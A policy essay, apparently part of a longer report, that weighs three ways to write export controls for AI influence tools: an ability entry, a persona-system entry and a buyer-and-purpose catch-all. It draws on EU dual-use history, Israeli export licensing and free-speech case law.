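The EU has tried both kinds of wording in its sanctions. According to Bromley, its 2011 measures against Iran and Syria covered technology that "may be used" to monitor phone or internet traffic, including some components also used in ordinary systems. Its 2017 sanctions on Venezuela kept the same list of technologies but described them as "intended primarily" for monitoring. Bromley takes the change as a sign that officials had learned from the earlier measures.

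Drafters could instead control only models that move opinions by more than, say, eight points in a standard test. But a buyer could download a small open-weight model that scored below that threshold and raise its score above it at home, using the method Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

A broad entry would also meet heavy opposition, as the European Commission found when it revised the EU's dual-use rules. A draft that leaked in summer 2016 defined surveillance technology to include biometrics, location tracking and deep packet inspection. Industry and several member states objected, and the Commission removed these categories before publishing its proposal that September.

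The published version still included lawful interception systems, through which phone companies hand over data to the police. Anyone who supplies a phone network has to build in such a system or leave room for one, so a control on interception could have become a control on phone networks. Three of the world's five makers of phone networks were European, and they competed with Huawei and ZTE in China. Text classification is similarly built into social networks, email services and search engines.

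Campaigners wanted a wide control list but worried about parts of it. The Greens in the European Parliament called for controls on technologies for "tracking, tracing and censoring", which might have covered Product A. Non-governmental organisations warned that another category, digital forensics, could include tools essential to computer security.

In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Brockmann suggests the more modest approach of adding Wassenaar or EU entries for specific sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, with technical parameters to help exporters classify the related models and training data. Facial recognition suits this treatment fairly well because it does one recognisable job. Language models suit it less well because the same model can sort political posts or invoices.

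### Controlling a complete persona system

An entry could leave the model alone and describe the finished product:

> **Illustrative wording:** Software, or a set of modules sold for use together, specially designed to do all of the following:
>
> - run more than 25 accounts in the names of invented people on services open to the public
> - automatically choose, write or publish those accounts' posts or reactions
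> - hide from the service or its users that one operator controls the accounts

Each of these features has ordinary uses. Companies schedule posts automatically, and many people hide their location online for good reasons. But it is much harder to think of an honest customer who needs all three at once.

Product C, the persona-management system, clearly meets the description, as would Team Jorge's AIMS. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* reports that journalists verified Team Jorge's claim that it could run social media campaigns through fake accounts. Products A and D fall outside the entry. Product B, the police monitoring system, does too, even if it uses fake accounts to read posts, because those accounts don't publish anything or react to anyone.

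The 25-account threshold protects people such as a dissident who uses software to keep three pseudonymous accounts apart. It also gives sellers a loophole, because a customer who wants 200 accounts could buy eight copies, each limited to 25. Officials would therefore have to add up everything a company supplies to the same customer.

Sellers would have other ways around the entry:

- They could leave the last click to a clerk and claim that the software doesn't post automatically. The sample wording anticipates this by including software that chooses or writes the posts.
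- They could sell the account manager, the writing tool and the location-hiding tool through three companies. The phrase "sold for use together" helps only if officials discover the connection.
- They could keep the software at home and sell the finished campaign, as in the case of the Lisbon firm. The entry would then need a matching licence for services to foreign clients.

The last problem is the most serious, because much of the business is services. Team Jorge charged millions of dollars for campaigns that its own staff ran.

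Officials would also struggle to tell from a campaign whether a listed product was used to produce it. In March 2026 the French agency Viginum detected a campaign aimed at France's municipal elections. SSRC's short summary, *VIGINUM Technical Report*, describes four websites with common technical features and suspicious accounts that promoted them on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook. Such evidence can show that a campaign was coordinated from abroad, but not whether the operator bought persona software or paid people to do the work.

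### Exemptions for the people who investigate

Security researchers had to wait years for exemptions from the 2013 intrusion software controls, so it would be sensible to write these ones at the start:

> **Illustrative wording:** This entry does not apply to:
>
> - simulations, or tests on a service whose owner has agreed to them
> - accounts that observe a service without posting, reacting or contacting anyone
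> - software, account lists or other material that people share to detect, report or respond to an influence operation

Tian and Rizoiu, who trained simulated operators to evade a detector, could rely on the exemption for simulations. A platform could test its own defences. If investigators in Paris obtained a copy of a persona system two days before an election, they could send it to colleagues in Ottawa immediately. An ordinary US licence application can take up to 90 days, which would be too long to help them.

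Outside researchers may be investigating the platform itself, so they shouldn't always need its agreement. Accounts that only observe would therefore be exempt. The exemption would not help someone who wanted to test whether a network removes fake posts, but a small test could stay below the 25-account threshold.

The exemptions depend on what the accounts do because almost anyone can claim to be a researcher. The supposed think tank in OpenAI's August 2026 report could easily have described its work as research. During the EU debate, the Greens proposed an exemption for "security testing tools without criminal intent", but an exporter can't determine intent from a technical specification. Korzak concludes from the Wassenaar dispute that it was difficult to write a workable definition that separated defensive tools from intrusive ones. The distinction may be somewhat easier to draw for fake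 accounts, since a detector doesn't need to deceive strangers, but there would still be borderline cases.

### Controlling the buyer and the purpose

A catch-all could ignore the software's features:

A new control could, for example, require a supplier to get a licence before providing software, a model or online access to a police, military or intelligence body, or to its contractor. The requirement would apply if the supplier knows, or officials have warned it, that the customer intends to identify, silence or impersonate people because of their lawful political expression.

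This control could cover any of the sample products. Selling Product A to an intelligence agency that planned to use it to hide criticism of the president would require a licence, but an ordinary social network could buy the same classifier without one. The words "online access" would extend the control to Product D, the general-purpose model, when a known abuser used it through an API. Teams that hunt for influence operations would need a licence only if they worked for a security body with such a plan.

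The rule would not cover a political party or private company that bought Product C. Extending it to all political customers would close this gap, but suppliers of ordinary campaign software would then have to investigate every party they served.

A seller might get around this kind of control by avoiding knowledge of how its product will be used, though not by redesigning it. It could sell through a reseller and ask no questions, or a security service could place its order through the tourism ministry. Drafters could require suppliers to investigate, but that was one of the most disputed parts of the Commission's 2016 proposal. The proposal included a catch-all for any unlisted dual-use item intended for people complicit in serious human rights violations, and also covered terrorism.

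The Federation of German Industries objected that companies could face severe penalties, including prison for individuals, over a duty that the text didn't clearly define. The European chemical industry's association predicted that companies would try to eliminate all risk, either by applying for more licences or by abandoning some regions. If AI companies also abandoned some regions, small newspapers and charities there, as well as the police, could lose useful tools.

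The European Parliament's trade committee supported a catch-all control but wanted to limit it to surveillance technology and remove terrorism as a ground for applying it. Parliament had proposed a catch-all for surveillance technology in October 2012, almost nine years before the EU adopted the present one.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Recommendations in Response to EU Commission's Public Consultation Guidelines* (2023) criticised draft EU guidance under which a product would count as specially designed for covert surveillance if it was "at least suitable" for it. The trade group wanted a decision tree and examples of sales that exporters should report. It also wanted exporters' responsibility to end with the checks they make at the time of export. That limit is reasonable for a component built into someone else's product, but less so for a hosted model, because the provider continues to handle the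 customer's requests.

DIGITALEUROPE would prefer an EU-wide list of excluded parties or countries of concern. A public list would be far easier for a small software company to use than a vague duty to foresee repression. But a listed contractor can open a company under a new name, as some spyware vendors have done.

Governments can also require buyers to promise how they will use a tool. Kogosowski (2021), in *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy*, reported that any state buying an Israeli cyber or intelligence system had to sign a new declaration before the exporter could get a licence. According to CBN's *Israel tightens restrictions on cyber exports over concerns of spyware abuse*, the buyer promised to use the system only against crime and terrorism, and Israel could have it limited or disconnected after a violation. A similar condition would suit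 a hosted model, because the provider can switch it off. However, a government whose laws treat criticism as terrorism could sign the declaration in good faith and still use the system against its critics.

SIPRI's analysis also suggests expanding military end-use controls to some high-risk destinations and users, including cases where an AI model might contribute to systematic and grave human rights violations. This proposal is close to the sample catch-all, though a smear campaign against a mayoral candidate would probably fall below that threshold.

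### The designs compared

| | Ability entry | Persona-system entry | Catch-all by buyer and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: moderation classifier | Usually covered | Not covered | Covered if a security body plans to silence critics |
| B: police monitoring system | Covered | Not covered | Covered if police target lawful expression |
| C: persona-management system | Covered | Covered | Covered for a security body or its contractor |
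| D: general-purpose model | Covered unless published | Not covered | Covered for a known abusive customer |
| Who might suffer by mistake | Researchers, newspapers, platforms and most AI users | Some researchers who test platforms with live posts | Customers whom cautious sellers abandon |
| Easiest way around it | Download a published model | Sell a campaign instead of software | Hide the real customer |

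Of the three options, the ability entry would burden defenders most and hinder a determined censor least. The other two are more promising and cover different sales. The persona-system entry would suit a government worried about fake accounts in foreign elections, while the catch-all would suit one worried about police monitoring of exiles.

### How Israel treats influence products

Israel might seem the most likely country to have such a rule, because it licenses spyware and is home to well-known sellers of influence operations. Stargardter (2026) reported in June that Viginum had linked the Israeli firm BlackCore to an online smear campaign against three left-wing candidates for mayor in France. Viginum's head said the same methods appeared to have been used in Angola, Togo and the Scottish elections. BlackCore had advertised its services to governments and political campaigns.

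According to a commentary from IEMed (2024), a Mediterranean policy institute, companies need the Israeli defence ministry's approval to export the country's military-security technology, even if they aren't registered in Israel. It is not at all clear that fake-account software falls into this category. The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by the Guardian and other outlets, reported that Team Jorge overlapped with another company run by its leader, Tal Hanan, which the ministry had endorsed. The endorsement doesn't mean officials approved any sale of fake accounts.

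Israel has extended its restrictions to tools that don't break into devices. Globes' *Defense Ministry sets sights on ADINT companies* reports that, under American pressure, the Defense Ministry barred the company Rayzone from exporting a surveillance tool based on the advertisements that reach a target. Officials had not previously supervised this kind of product. This is a useful precedent for Product B, which also builds intelligence from data that people give away in everyday life.

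Export controls can also cover defensive products. Globes' *Defense Ministry to require cyber export permits* describes a draft order that would require permits for certain systems that protect against cyberattacks. A maker of tools for detecting influence operations could reasonably worry about similar controls.

Israel is also discussing a new law on civilian dual-use exports. Shibolet's *Q1 2026 International Trade Regulation Update* (2026) explains that the draft, published in March, would create a catch-all control for weapons of mass destruction, sanctions evasion and terrorism. It would also require licensing for brokering and technical assistance and make company officers personally liable. Those provisions could help against firms that sell services, but the grounds for the catch-all don't include election interference or the repression of critics.

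Israel has treated domestic influence campaigns as a police matter. The Yeshiva World's *ISRAEL POLICE WARNING* (2026) reports that a senior officer wrote to technology companies involved in social media promotion to warn them against improper political influence campaigns before the country's 2026 election.

### When does a licence restrict speech?

Software is partly a way of expressing ideas, and American courts have considered this in export cases. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption much as it treated weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it, but officials told him he needed a licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in 1999. It held that the source code was expression and that the rules gave officials too much discretion to block publication in advance, without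 prompt review by a court. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also recognised that code performs functions, which may justify regulating it more than a book. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

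These cases don't settle what would happen to a control on language models. People read source code, but nobody reads billions of model weights to learn what a developer thinks, so a government could argue that weights are closer to a machine than to an essay. The developer could reply that the model's main output is text.

The ability entry would be the hardest to defend in an American court because it singles out political subjects, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that depend on what speech is about. It could also interfere with moderation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own rules. The persona-system entry would be easier to defend because it depends on automation, concealment and the number of accounts rather than what the posts say. Even so, officials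 would need narrow criteria and short deadlines, and a rejected exporter should be able to appeal quickly to a judge.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets a similar test. A government may restrict expression only through law, for one of a few purposes such as national security or other people's rights, and only as far as necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that the law must be precise and the restriction proportionate. A licence requirement for every political text generator would almost certainly fail this test, since it would burden millions of lawful writers to hinder a few propagandists. A licence requirement for persona systems has a better chance of passing. Whether the catch-all passed would depend heavily on how clearly the law defined silencing and impersonation.

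### Moderation to one government, censorship to another

Governments often abuse spyware, but few will publicly defend hacking a journalist's phone to protect a minister from embarrassment. They openly disagree, however, about when speech may be restricted. Bromley notes that human rights law never permits torture but lets states restrict expression and privacy for certain legitimate reasons. An official who finds that a buyer deletes posts therefore still has to decide whether the buyer had a legitimate reason, which isn't necessary when a buyer tortures prisoners.

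Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and generally legal in the United States. If a German network uses Product A to remove it, German officials will see the removal as compliance with the law, while an American with a broad view of free speech may see it as censorship.

This disagreement already affects how governments treat individuals. In May 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans", and in December the State Department applied similar bans to five European advocates of content moderation. Many European officials see the same work as protecting users from threats, fraud and illegal hatred.

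The dispute could easily carry over into licensing. Since 2020, American officials have considered censorship when they review export applications. Suppose a US company needed a licence to sell Product A, a classifier, to a French social network that had to remove illegal posts under EU law. An American official could refuse the licence, arguing that the classifier would censor people. A French official reviewing a similar sale from France to the US might approve it as a safety tool.

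Loose terms make this problem worse. *Rethinking How We Talk about Spyware Regulation*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, argues that states can interpret terms such as "dual-use" and "human security" to suit their own export policies. "Dual-use", for example, assumes that some uses of spyware are legitimate without establishing which. "Disinformation" would be even easier to misuse, because a government can apply it to any report that embarrasses it.

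Fake accounts are a sounder basis for a control than opinions are, but many governments want to keep the option of using them. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines during the pandemic. Russia, which has an effective veto over any Wassenaar entry, sponsors some of the best-documented influence operations.

### Would a narrow control be worth having?

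Supporters of a new control can point to firms like BlackCore, whose alleged work spans several countries. Voters in Angola or Scotland can't regulate a company in Israel, but Israel could require it to get an export licence and explain who its foreign customers are and what they want. Refusing even a few licences might matter when the number of specialised sellers is small. Licensing would also create records for prosecutors and make it risky for managers to lie. If the requirement covered only complete persona systems and campaigns run with them, defenders would lose very little, because detection and moderation don't require large numbers of fake personas that talk to strangers.

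Supporters also wouldn't have to wait for Russia's consent. The EU can now add items to its own list, and Korzak points out that a 2018 American law on emerging technologies could allow the United States to control spyware beyond the Wassenaar list. The same power might extend to persona systems if officials could show that these systems threatened national security.

Opponents can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that the control would achieve much. Russian and Chinese state operators can build their own systems or buy them at home. A commercial seller can move to a country without the rule, and a customer can assemble a cruder version from free models and ordinary marketing software. Platforms can already remove fake accounts without proving that an export took place.

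Critics' most serious objection is that even if the control failed, officials would still have a legal reason to ask who was buying tools for political communication and what those buyers planned to say. A cautious government might use that power only against firms that run hundreds of fake personas, but its successor could redefine deception to include anonymous critics or moderation it disliked. An expiry date and quick access to the courts would reduce this danger but not remove it, particularly where the legislature and judges usually side with the government.
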